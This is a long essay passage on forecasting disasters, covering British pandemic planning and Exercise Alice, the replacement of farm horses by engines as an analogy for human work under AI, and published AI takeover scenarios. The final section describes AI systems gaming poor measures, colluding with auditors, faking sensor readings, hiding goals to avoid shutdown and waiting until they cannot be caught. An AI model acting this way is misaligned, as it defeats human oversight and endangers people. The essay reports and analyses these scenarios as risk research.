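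No one had planned the lockdown either. Officials had intended to encourage healthy people to carry on as normal, and to rely more on advice than on legal orders. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry that the Treasury had made no plans for asking the whole population to stay at home for months. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, described the lockdown as improvised, with no guidelines on when to impose it or what it should achieve. The economy shrank by a quarter between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. The planners had rightly expected a great many deaths, but they had not worked out the harm the response could do.

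### Why nobody filled the gap

Hallett gives several reasons. Planners treated their worst case for influenza as if it represented every possible pandemic. They also asked how to handle the sick and the dead before asking how to prevent the illness. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, had complained about this since 2013 and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record". Nobody revised the 2011 strategy before COVID-19 arrived, and ministers did not press their advisers hard enough.

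Risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for it and received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own use. She is not convinced that a national plan ever existed. If there was none, anyone who read the assessments and worried about a coronavirus would have been falsely reassured.

Katharine Hammond, who led the unit that produced the risk assessments, said that no government can plan for everything and that her unit did not have enough staff to work through many versions of a pandemic. It relied on building general capabilities and adapting them quickly. That is a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty, but Britain had not built the capability it needed most, testing and tracing that could grow with an outbreak. Some government departments also called the pandemic a "black swan",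 an event nobody could have foreseen. Hallett rejects this because the world had seen two dangerous new coronaviruses in the previous 20 years.

Outside experts had not noticed the gap either. The Global Health Security Index of October 2019, a joint project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins center, scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second. Both went on to have higher death rates than the world as a whole, by a rough comparison. Hallett's figure of 225,668 recorded deaths in Britain comes to about 3,400 per million people, while her estimate of 22 million excess deaths worldwide comes to about 2,800 per million. The United States lost more than a million people, a rate similar to Britain's.

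This test is partly unfair. Countries with high preparedness scores tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. These countries also count their dead more completely, which distorts any ranking based on recorded deaths. And a country with busy international airports may import a virus many times before anyone detects it. In a 2023 paper in *BMJ Global Health*, Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age and undercounting and found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. But a large research collaboration had reported in *The Lancet* in 2022 that preparedness scores had no meaningful relationship with infection or fatality rates. The same study found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another.

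The index may therefore separate countries with working laboratories from countries without them, but it was little help in predicting which well-equipped countries would cope. Hallett makes a simpler objection, that Britain was prepared only to carry out the 2011 strategy. The government effectively abandoned that strategy when the virus arrived.

### What Exercise Alice proves

In 2015 a traveler returning from the Middle East started a large outbreak of MERS in South Korean hospitals. Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, wanted to know how her own country would manage a similar outbreak. In *From the Chief Medical Officer to Participants in Exercise ALICE* (Davies, 2016), she invited officials to a one-day exercise to find out.

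In the scenario described in Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016), sixty pilgrims come home from Saudi Arabia, apparently healthy. Ten days later, three of them go to three busy hospitals with what looks like flu. The outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible exposures. The list of participants includes Davies and Chris Whitty, who had succeeded her by the time COVID-19 arrived.

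The participants ran into many of the problems of 2020. They worried about whether there would be enough protective equipment and whether staff knew how to use it. There was no systematic way to take samples from people outside hospitals. They argued most about whether the government should legally confine people who had been exposed but felt well, or ask them to stay at home. South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people, and the group discussed holding people in hotels, as the Koreans had done. Some participants thought compulsory quarantine was impractical and legally doubtful. The group did not settle the question, and asked for a plan comparing the costs and benefits of the options. The report closes with a table of 12 actions, in which the column for the person or body responsible for each is blank.

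This is the best evidence for the view that the right scenario existed and officials failed to act on it. Moosa Qureshi, a hospital consultant, obtained the report through a freedom of information request. Public Health England had earlier refused to release details on grounds of national security, according to City AM's *Government ran secret coronavirus outbreak exercise five years ago*. The health department had argued that Cygnus was irrelevant to COVID-19 because it concerned influenza. World Socialist Web Site (2021), a partisan outlet, quotes Qureshi's reply that officials had modeled a range of pandemics in the preceding five years.

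In June 2003, after SARS reached Britain, an exercise called Shipshape showed the need for contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a strategy for care homes. An exercise in Northern Ireland that December led to a call for more discussion of how to prevent the initial spread. Hallett concludes that Britain would have been better prepared in 2020 if it had heeded the lessons of SARS.

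What officials did after Alice is harder to establish. In *Freedom of Information requests* (2022), the UK Health Security Agency, which took over from Public Health England, answered a request about each of the exercise's 12 actions. It said four of them, including the training video on protective equipment and the plan for fast clinical trials, were outside its predecessor's remit, so other bodies may have carried them out. For other actions, it pointed to published guidance and said staff had successfully managed an imported MERS case in August 2018. It said the background research on quarantine had gone into its guidance, but any decision to make quarantine compulsory was for somebody else. So officials followed up parts of the exercise, but the question about quarantine that had divided the participants remained open.

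Alice also supports the opposite reading, that the scenarios focused attention on too narrow a mechanism. Its organizers chose a coronavirus but kept the outbreak small. Participants used a definition of close contact that required more than 15 minutes face to face, indoors, with a confirmed patient who had symptoms. They questioned this definition, but using it to trace COVID-19 would have missed everyone infected by a person who still felt well. If officials had completed all 12 actions, Britain would have had a MERS video, answers to common questions about MERS and a quarantine plan for perhaps hundreds of people. These would have helped in January 2020, but much less in late March, when many thousands of people were catching the virus every day. England's program for dangerous airborne diseases was also small, with eight hospital beds.

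After a larger outbreak of MERS in 2015, South Korea changed its laws so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency and officials could trace contacts through phone and payment records. It recorded fewer than 1,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020. One country's experience isn't proof, and several of its neighbors also did well, but it suggests that a MERS scenario could lead to useful preparation if people took it seriously enough.

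British officials left useful work undone, but their assumptions explain why few saw it as urgent. Those who planned for new coronaviruses expected a small outbreak that would not require mass testing, while those who planned for a pandemic saw little use for mass testing because they expected to be unable to stop the spread. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this belief that a pandemic could not be stopped did more damage than planning for the wrong virus. The argument is convenient for Hancock, who had been in office for 18 months without changing the strategy. But his predecessor agreed that the belief was a fundamental failure, and Whitty said he "half" agreed. If Hancock is right, the British plan might also have failed against severe influenza, the disease it was written for.

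### The vaccine research that carried over

The organizers of Event 201 told their players that there was no chance of a vaccine in the first year. Britain began vaccinating the public on December 8, 2020, less than a year after doctors noticed the Wuhan cluster. Scientists developed a vaccine this quickly partly because they had spent years working on SARS and MERS, neither of which was then a large threat to most countries. The World Health Organization had listed both diseases as urgent research priorities in 2017. In 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an infection nobody had yet seen.

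Coronaviruses enter human cells using a *spike protein*, which changes shape in the process. A vaccine should teach the immune system to recognize the shape the spike has before entry, but the protein is unstable and easily flips into its later shape. By 2017, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and several universities had found a way to prevent this in the MERS coronavirus. They replaced two of the protein's building blocks with proline, a stiffer one, which held the spike in its early shape.

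When Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, the researchers could make the same two changes at the matching place in its spike. Moderna wrote the instructions for this protein into messenger RNA, a molecule that cells read to build proteins. The first volunteer received a dose on March 16, a week before Britain's lockdown. Pfizer and BioNTech used the same two changes. A team at Oxford used a modified chimpanzee virus to carry the new spike's gene into cells. The team had already tested this virus in people as a carrier for the MERS spike's gene.

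The work carried over because the researchers had studied a part that all coronaviruses have. They also had delivery methods that let them swap in a new genetic sequence without redesigning the rest. They did not need to know how many people would fall ill, or whether patients would be contagious before showing symptoms. In this respect, their work resembled Dunn's rule for the cooling pumps.

British officials had hoped for something similar from their influenza plans, and used the phrase "ready for flu, ready for anything". But the plans mostly covered how to cope with an expected number of sick and dying people, and were little help to a government that decided to stop the spread. The vaccine research would also have been less useful against a virus from an unfamiliar family. Messenger RNA would still have been a quick way to deliver a protein, but scientists would first have had to find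 the right protein and learn how to keep it in shape, as they had already done for coronaviruses.

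## Horses and engines: what resource competition predicts for humans

The oil shock, the accident at Three Mile Island and the COVID-19 pandemic each had an identifiable start. Engines replaced American farm horses over about forty years, and no single event set off the change. It happened because farmers preferred to spend their money on engines, not because anyone attacked the horses. Some writers on AI think people could lose their place in the economy, and much of their influence, in the same way.

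Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared people to horses in *Horses*, a short piece from December 2025. Engines improved steadily for two centuries, he writes, but for most of that time they had little effect on horses. Then 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Jones concludes that a machine can improve steadily and still overtake its rival suddenly. He thinks this is happening to him, because Anthropic's model Claude is automating his job. He hopes people will get the two decades that horses had, but expects them to get much less.

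### What the census shows

We can check his figures against the agricultural census. The counts below come from the US Department of Agriculture's *Horses and Mules*, and the last column divides them by the human population.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.6 million | 28 |
| 1910 | 24.1 million | 26 |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 24 |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 15 |
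| 1940 | 13.9 million | 11 |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 5 |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | 2 |

The number of horses and mules fell by 60 percent between 1930 and 1950, not 90 percent. Jones's chart shows horses per person, which makes the loss look larger because the human population was growing, but even that figure fell by only two-thirds in those twenty years. He also writes that 93 percent of the 25 million horses of 1920 were gone "not very long after". That is about right for horses per person by 1959, but the number of horses and mules had fallen by 88 percent, and that took 39 years. The steepest decline in the table was 79 percent, from 1940 to 1959.

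The decline also began well before 1930. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts the peak on farms at 26.7 million animals in 1918. The decline started earlier in cities. According to USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), the number of horses kept off farms fell from 3.2 million in 1910 to 1.7 million in 1920. The decline on farms then accelerated. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) gives a fall of 44 percent from 1920 to 1940, 46 percent in the 1940s and 57 percent from 1950 to 1958. These work out at about 3, 6 and 10 percent a year.

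Jones also treats engines as one technology that kept getting better, but steam engines at first made more work for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how the railway ruined the coach trade between Liverpool and Manchester, where the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. One coach owner had predicted "annihilation" in 1831, and he was right about the coaches. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

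Even the gasoline tractor took over farm work one task at a time. The first models were huge and could do little in the field besides plowing and harrowing. The Farmall of 1924 could also drive between rows of growing corn. Rubber tires, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Olmstead and Rhode report that general-purpose models rose from 38 percent of tractor sales in 1935 to 85 percent in 1940, just before the number of horses began to fall faster.

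Jones's main point still holds after these corrections. A farmer choosing between a horse and a tractor compares their costs, and a modest improvement in the tractor can reverse the choice. The number of horses then falls slowly, because a farmer who has decided never to buy another horse may still keep a healthy one he already owns. Breeding figures reflect the decision more directly. Frame (1927), in *The Horse and Mule Outlook*, a circular for Missouri farmers, reports that the number of foals born each year for every 1,000 horses and mules fell from 63 in 1920 to 34 in 1926. Over the same six years, the number of animals on farms fell by 15 percent. The breeding rate is the better comparison for human workers, because an employer can dismiss a worker much sooner than a horse dies of old age.

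### The chess example

Jones gives chess as a second example of machines improving steadily and humans losing suddenly. He writes that chess programs have gained about 50 rating points a year since 1985. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90 percent.

Chess players use the Elo system, which converts a difference in ratings into an expected score, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth half. A player who leads by *d* points can expect this score per game:

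1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

With no lead, the expected score is 0.5. For a score of 0.9, the term 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup> must equal 1/9, so *d* is 400 × log<sub>10</sub> 9, or about 382 points. Moving from 382 points ahead to 382 behind is a swing of about 763 points, which takes 15 years at 50 points a year, rather than ten. Ten years at that rate would only lower a grandmaster's expected score from 81 percent to 19 percent. The starting date is also doubtful, because IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, although it ran on hardware that nobody had at home.

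The formula still explains why steady progress can look sudden. A program 800 points behind scores about 1 percent. If it gains 50 points a year, after eight years it is 400 points behind and scores 9 percent, and sixteen years after that it scores 91 percent. Somebody who saw only the results would notice little change in the first eight years and a reversal in the next sixteen. But a rating only predicts who wins. Grandmasters lose to computers and still earn a living, because people like to watch people play. The argument needs another step to get from being worse at something to disappearing, and two well-known models could supply it, one from ecology and one from economics.

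### Two species and one food supply

In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed equations that ecologists still use for two species that live on the same limited resources. Suppose that species A could reach a population of *K*<sub>A</sub> if it lived alone, and species B a population of *K*<sub>B</sub>. Let *a* be the amount that one member of B takes from A's resources, compared with what one member of A uses, and let *b* be the same thing in reverse. Then:

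Growth of A = *r*<sub>A</sub> × A × (1 − (A + *a*B) / *K*<sub>A</sub>)

Growth of B = *r*<sub>B</sub> × B × (1 − (B + *b*A) / *K*<sub>B</sub>)

Each *r* is a species' growth rate when resources are plentiful. As the two populations use them up, the last bracket shrinks, and when it drops below zero, the species declines.

B drives A to extinction if a full population of B leaves too little for even a few members of A (*a* × *K*<sub>B</sub> > *K*<sub>A</sub>) and a full population of A leaves enough for B to get started (*b* × *K*<sub>A</sub> < *K*<sub>B</sub>). Ecologists call this outcome *competitive exclusion*.

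If *K*<sub>A</sub> = 1,000, *K*<sub>B</sub> = 2,000, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, and ten members of B arrive among 1,000 of A, then B's bracket is 1 − (10 + 500) / 2,000 = 0.745, so B grows at about three-quarters of its top speed. Once there are 1,250 of B, they use everything that 1,000 of A would need, so A declines no matter how few of its members are left, and B goes on growing to 2,000. If *K*<sub>B</sub> were 1,000 instead, a full population of B would use only what 800 of A need. A would then lose two-thirds of its numbers but survive, and the two populations would settle at about 333 of A and 833 of B.

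No member of B ever attacks a member of A. The growth rates affect how long the process takes but not who wins, because the two conditions contain only the other four numbers. This makes the model attractive to people who worry about AI, because data centers and factories need land and energy, and so do people. But nobody has measured these numbers for people and AI systems, and the equations leave out law, trade and any decision by the stronger side to take less than it could.

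Resource competition is also the wrong model for horses, because tractors don't eat oats. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that a farm horse needed about three acres of cropland a year, and that between 1880 and 1920 the country's farm horses and mules ate the output of about 22 percent of all the cropland harvested. The land that fed horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960, and farmers could use the freed land to produce food for people. The LessWrong essay adds that the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Horses were disappearing even as their food became cheaper, because they were competing with tractors for farmers' money.

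### Work that does not pay for its keep

Economists often answer fears about automation by pointing to *comparative advantage*. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* explains the idea with a master weaver who does every job better and faster than an apprentice. The apprentice still has useful work winding bobbins, because an hour the master spends winding is an hour away from the loom.

The LessWrong essay applies this to a horse that can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor that can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. In the time it takes each to plow an acre, the horse could haul 5 ton-miles and the tractor 10, so the horse should plow. A farmer with three acres to plow gives one to the horse and two to the tractor, which then has time to haul 30 ton-miles. Without the horse, the tractor has to plow all three acres and can haul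 only 20 ton-miles, so having the horse gives the farmer an extra 10 ton-miles of hauling a day.

Comparative advantage guarantees that the horse has useful work to do, but not that the work covers its upkeep. Whether the farmer keeps the horse therefore depends on the price of hauling and the cost of upkeep. Suppose the horse adds 10 ton-miles of hauling a day and customers pay 10 cents a ton-mile, so it brings in $1. Upkeep is 60 cents a day for feed and 20 cents for stabling, vet's bills and the farmer's time, which leaves a profit of 20 cents. Then trucks push the price of hauling down to 4 cents a ton-mile. The horse has the same comparative advantage and adds the same 10 ton-miles, but now brings in only 40 cents. Even if the price of feed halves, upkeep is 50 cents, and the farmer loses 10 cents a day.

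A reader asked why cheaper feed had not saved the horse, and the essay's writer guessed that the other costs had not fallen. The labor figures fit this guess. Olmstead and Rhode quote a USDA estimate that farmers spent 792 million hours looking after horses in 1944. Csorba counts 12.6 million horses and mules on farms that year, which works out to about 63 hours per animal. Farmers also had to feed the animals all year, but Csorba reports that by 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days a year.

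The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses as early as 1966, and unemployment above 10 percent in 1982 seemed to support the comparison. Unemployment then fell and has mostly stayed far below that level, so most economists now dismiss the analogy. The failed prediction is a reason for caution about similar ones, but it doesn't show that wages can never fall below the cost of living, because the machines of Leontief's time could do only a small part of what people do.

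People may also face a danger that horses did not. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, on the European settlement of America. Native Americans could have kept their land and traded with Europeans, but Europeans may have valued the land more than its inhabitants' labor. If AI companies outbid people for land and energy, the cost of living could rise while wages fall, and both the ecological and economic models would apply.

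In the discussion under the horse essay, its writer sketched a simple model of how wages might move. Firms can make the same goods either with people and machines together or with machines alone, and investors put their money wherever it earns more. If labor gets two-thirds of the income from the first method, the yearly growth of wages works out as:

Wage growth = 1.5 × *h* − 0.5 × *m*

*h* is the yearly improvement in technology that people use, and *m* is the yearly improvement in technology that needs no people. If *h* is 2 percent and *m* is 3 percent, wages rise by 1.5 percent a year. If *m* is 10 percent instead, wages fall by 2 percent a year and halve in about 35 years. Wages fall whenever *m* is more than three times *h*. This result depends heavily on the assumption that machines alone can make everything that people can.

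### Reasons why people might fare better

The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok rejects that assumption. He had written that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people do, would not make human labor worthless, and readers kept asking him about horses. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives three reasons why people are in a better position than horses.

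One difference is that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is not a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute replaces the same number of workers in every task, so an AI system that does the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists doesn't qualify. People can then specialize in what AI does relatively badly, and they produce more when there is more AI. Tabarrok grants that the price of what they produce could still fall faster than their output rises.

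But tractors did not replace horses at a constant rate either. They could plow years before they could cultivate corn. Csorba found that in 1956 horses and mules still pulled the planter on 12 percent of the acreage planted with corn and cotton planters, but did only 2 percent of the grain drilling. By Tabarrok's definition, tractors and horses were imperfect substitutes for decades, which slowed the loss of horses but did not prevent it.

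Tabarrok also argues that technology and investment make people more productive, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. Food has become very cheap, but farmers still earn a living because machines let each of them grow much more. This is a real difference, though horses also gained from technology for centuries. A horse on a canal towpath could pull about 50 times as much as on a road. Horses changed occupation too. Frame writes that when cars ended the demand for smart driving horses, buyers still wanted heavy ones. The gains ended when machines could do the whole job. Tabarrok expects people to keep moving up until they run research labs or companies staffed by AI, but he doesn't explain why AI systems couldn't learn to run companies too.

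His remaining reason is that people own the AI systems and will spend much of the new income on things that other people provide, such as restaurant service, health care and handmade luxuries. This is less reassuring for the many people who have little to sell except their work than for those who own something. Those workers share in the income only if owners want to buy their work or if a government redistributes the money.

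Voters could demand a guaranteed income, whereas horses had only the Horse Association of America, a lobby that blamed tractors for farm bankruptcies. Such an income would break the link between wages and survival, and it might be enough to prevent the poverty that the upkeep argument predicts. It would not prevent disempowerment, since a person can live comfortably on a pension without having any say in decisions. The history of horses can't be used to predict whether governments would keep listening to voters whose work they no longer needed.

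Horses also differed from people in that farmers decided whether the horses bred. Most of the early decline happened because farmers bred fewer foals. According to Csorba, federally inspected slaughterhouses killed only 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, although the share reached almost half by 1956. The decline of horses is therefore better evidence about how people might lose work than about how they might die.

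Tabarrok names conditions under which he would be wrong. If AI stopped getting smarter while robots improved greatly, machines could replace many workers without making everyone else much richer. Readers of his earlier post, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, also thought he conceded that guaranteed work may not pay enough to buy food. The two sides mostly disagree about how general a substitute AI will be for human workers, and economic theory can't settle that.

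### Gorillas, Neanderthals and the Spanish conquests

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), compares people who build superhuman AI to the ancestors of gorillas, whose descendants now depend on what humans do. People who clear a forest for farmland or timber usually have nothing against the gorillas in it. Habitat loss explains only part of the gorillas' decline, because hunting and Ebola have also killed many. Mountain gorillas, which have no say in whether people harm or protect them, have recovered to more than 1,000 after people spent decades paying for guards and vets.

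Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, several thousand years after modern humans began arriving in Europe. Researchers still disagree about whether the newcomers took the Neanderthals' game and territory or whether small, isolated Neanderthal groups were already dying out. The two populations also had children together, and most people outside Africa carry about 2 percent Neanderthal DNA. Neanderthals were therefore partly absorbed into the modern human population, which has no obvious counterpart between people and machines.

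The Spanish conquests were violent and quick. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Tens of thousands of local allies did much of the fighting, and smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population. In Peru in 1532, just after a civil war, Francisco Pizarro and fewer than 200 men seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa by surprise at a meeting. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became the lead author of *AI 2027*, cited both conquests in a 2020 essay as evidence that a small group can take over a much larger society without overwhelming technology. The conquests are weaker evidence for this than they appear from the number of soldiers alone, because allies and disease also helped the Spanish.

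In each case the less capable side lost, but each suggests a different precaution. If people are like gorillas, they need secure legal claims to land and energy. If they are like the Aztecs, they should watch for AI systems that win human allies or exploit human quarrels. If they are like farm horses, they need an income that doesn't depend on wages. A society that took only one of these precautions could still lose in another way.

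The agreement among these cases about who loses is also weaker evidence than it seems, because writers choose the cases for how they ended. One reader of the horse essay suggested comparing humans to the Amish instead. The Amish farm by older methods inside a far more powerful society, which mostly leaves them alone.

### Which numbers gave warning

In the 1910s and 1920s an observer could have followed horse prices, tractors or foals. Frame's circular has figures for all three:

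| | 1910 | 1920 | 1925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and mules on farms | 24.0 million | 25.3 million | 22.3 million |
| Average price of a horse | $146 | $119 | $78 |
| Foals per 1,000 horses and mules | 88 | 63 | 37 |
| Tractors on farms | hardly any | 246,000 | 507,000 |

Early tractor numbers were a poor warning of the horse's decline, although tractors are its best-remembered cause. On a sample of Illinois farms, each tractor replaced a little over two horses. At that rate, the tractors of 1920 could account for only about half a million animals out of 25 million. Cars and trucks displaced more horses early on, as their number in the United States rose from 1.3 million in 1913 to 22.3 million in 1926. Tractors did not outnumber horses and mules on farms until the 1950s. Southeast AgNet (2026) gives 4.69 million tractors and 4.1 million animals in the 1954 census.

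Comparing the costs of farming with horses and with tractors would not have helped much to predict the switch. Olmstead and Rhode show that the spread of tractors itself lowered the prices of horses and feed. This made horses cheaper to keep, so the two methods seemed to cost about the same even while farmers were switching.

The earliest signal was the price of horses, which peaked relative to other goods in 1911, seven years before the number of animals on farms did. But several things affected prices at once. The First World War held them up, and the farm slump after 1920 pushed them down. Frame also found a regular cycle going back to 1867, in which horses were expensive for ten or twelve years and then cheap for about as long. That cycle suggested that prices would rise again after the lows of the 1920s.

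The number of foals was the best guide to the coming decline in horses. Between 1910 and 1920, it fell by 28 percent relative to the number of horses and mules, while the total number of these animals was still rising. A horse takes about four years to reach working age, so the foals of one year largely determine the supply of young work animals four years later, much as rain on the upper Ganges determines later floods downstream in Wack's example. At the breeding rate of 1925, farmers would have needed almost 28 years to replace the country's horses, but Frame estimated that the average horse lived no more than 20. The nearest human equivalent may be the number of beginners employers hire and train, which can fall while total employment still grows.

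But people who had the foal figures disagreed about what they meant. The Southern Planter (1936), a farm magazine, called them "appalling" because it expected a shortage of work animals. *Work Horses Scarce, Prices Are Higher*, a newspaper item from about 1935, reported that the number of colts had stopped falling in 1932 and had risen in the next two years. A breeder could easily have concluded that the old cycle was turning. The figures indicated the future supply of horses, but not the future demand for them. Colts born in 1934 were ready for work in about 1938, when most farmers who bought a tractor could get one that did nearly everything a horse did.

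Frame came close to foreseeing that as well. He named the jobs that still required horses and mules. He expected tractors to cultivate corn soon, and he reported that some authorities believed somebody would soon invent a mechanical cotton picker. Farmers eventually got both. He also wrote that the horseless farm was not near, and by Csorba's figures, 38 percent of farms still had a horse or mule in 1954. But he wrongly expected the number of horses and mules to settle at a new normal level, after which prices would rise and fall as they had before motor vehicles. His list of jobs would have been a better guide for a breeder than his forecast of a price cycle.

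## Stories of AI takeover, and the claim that the end is easier to predict than the path

In most stories of AI takeover, the AI systems have goals, at least in the sense that a chess program plays as if it wanted to win. If those goals conflict with what people want and the systems become powerful enough, people will face an opponent. Farm horses never faced one, because the tractors that replaced them had no goals.

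Researchers call an AI system *aligned* if its goals match what people want from it, and *misaligned* if they don't. A system can become misaligned because its developers reward the wrong thing, just as a company that pays its sales staff for every signed contract can end up with customers who never pay. Even if developers reward the right thing, the system can learn a different goal that also earned good scores in training. Researchers often compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception.

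### Four stories

By 2021 researchers had published at least seven detailed takeover stories. These are four of the best known:

| Story | What the AI systems pursue | How people lose control | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system outgrows all others (Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014) | A badly chosen goal, or one that arose by accident in training | Suddenly, because the system improves faster than anyone can respond | Probably extinction |
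| *What failure looks like*, part 1 (Paul Christiano, 2019) | Good scores on poor measures of what people want | Gradually, with no single point of no return | They may survive but decide little |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 (Christiano, 2019) | Influence, as a means to other goals | Many systems fail together in a crisis, and nobody can get rid of them | Extinction or permanent loss of influence |
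| "Production Web" (Andrew Critch, 2021) | Maximum output | Automated industries grow until people can no longer restrain them | Extinction, as industry uses up water and oxygen |

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described many possible futures, but most readers remember the one in which a single system quickly becomes better than people at every mental task. The word "superintelligence" now usually means such a system. The story depends on speed because the world around the system is much like today's, and governments and rival companies would have time to act if the system took decades to improve.

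Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote his two stories, left out the sudden jump. In part 1, people give AI systems more and more of society's work and judge them by what they can measure. A system that a city has trained to reduce reported crime can lower the figure by preventing crimes or by making people less likely to report them. In a follow-up story from 2021, a factory colludes with its auditors and reports an excellent quarter despite having no real revenue. People respond by adding sensors and punishing collusion. These fixes work until it becomes easier for the systems to control what the sensors show than to make the world better.

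In part 2, the systems learn goals that have little to do with their work, such as not being shut down. A system with that goal behaves well in training, because its developers would shut it down if it misbehaved. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail, the failures spread to others, and people cannot regain control after the crisis.

Critch, another AI researcher, imagined systems whose owners trained them only to produce, so human approval has no effect on what they do. He also wrote a faster version in which the first year seems wonderful, with free housing and food for many people. Any country that tries to slow down falls behind. By the second year, everybody depends on the machines, which are too well defended to stop.

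Nobody knows yet how well these stories would do on the four questions we asked about Shell's planners. All four stories predict lasting disempowerment and describe a mechanism. None gives a date, and only part 2 describes a trigger, which could be almost any large crisis. The stories also require different preparations. Better measurement and more honest auditing would help against part 1, but in part 2 closer inspection might only teach the systems to hide their goals.

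The stories also differ in how much warning people get. A *warning shot* is an AI accident serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough to recover from. Christiano's factory story contains many of them, because systems start cheating before they are good at it. But if AI systems could plan far ahead from the beginning, the factory and the auditors would both realize that they would eventually be caught, and would wait. Several years without accidents would be good news if systems cheat as soon as they can, but almost no evidence of safety if they can plan to wait. Accidents may not help much either, because a series of them could damage the institutions people would need to respond to the next one.

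### Which story did researchers believe?

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, most of them at leading organizations in the field, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future, and divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The five were Bostrom's scenario, the two parts of *What failure looks like*, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

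The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each named scenario and 20 percent for "other". The medians add up to less than 100 percent because each is the middle answer to a separate question. Individual researchers often thought some of the five scenarios much more likely than others. Almost two-thirds of them gave at least three of the options 10 percent or less, yet every option got 70 percent or more from at least one researcher. The medians are similar partly because the answers of people with different favorites cancel out.

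The researchers were also unsure of their own answers. Their median self-rated confidence was 2, on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

So in 2020 the people who had thought most about AI catastrophe did not know which mechanism to expect. A government that asked two of them what to prepare for might have got very different answers. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had also lowered their estimate for Bostrom's scenario since they entered the field, and almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years. Respondents had to assume the end in order to answer, so the survey doesn't show that they agreed about the end while disagreeing about the path.

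The 20 percent for "other" includes scenarios that people had already thought of, so it does not measure the chance of a catastrophe that nobody has foreseen. Some respondents wrote down what they had in mind, and at least a few described variations on the named scenarios. Most of the remaining ideas had occurred to somebody but had not been written up in public. Someone with a story like "Production Web" in mind in 2020 might have counted it as "other", though it was well known a year later. The share for unknown mechanisms could therefore be well below 20 percent. It could also be higher, since the people who saw a shortened fault tree underestimated the share of "all other problems". Clarke and his colleagues did not try a version of the survey with fewer scenarios, which might have shown whether researchers make the same mistake.

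### Christiano's own estimates

Fortune (2023) quoted Christiano as giving a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. By then he was most worried about a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. If the first year passes safely, his figures imply a risk of about 6 percent in each of the following two.

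In November 2026 he gave a series of lectures, and Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published the transcript as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He said that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50%. He expects them to be more careful, but still called the risk over the next three years high. He also said that any such number is somebody's opinion, because no quantitative model or set of similar past events supports one.

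These estimates can't be compared to show a trend, because the 2023 figure had no deadline and counted only takeovers with mass death, while the coin-flip estimate assumes a reckless way of building AI. His view of the timing has clearly changed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in fairly gradual progress. He now thinks that if AI systems completely took over AI research, they might improve algorithms more in six months than people have in almost a decade.

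The danger he describes also no longer fits one row of the table. Developers train AI systems to maximize reward, which resembles the poor measures of part 1. He fears that this could lead the systems to seek power and hide what they have done, as in part 2, and that rapid progress could then leave people no time to correct the problem, as in Bostrom's story. If he is right, a single catastrophe could combine elements of all three stories.

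### Sable, lottery tickets and ice cubes

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it matters much less which story is right. His warnings have had mixed results. According to *Book review*, an essay on his latest book, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that Yudkowsky "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

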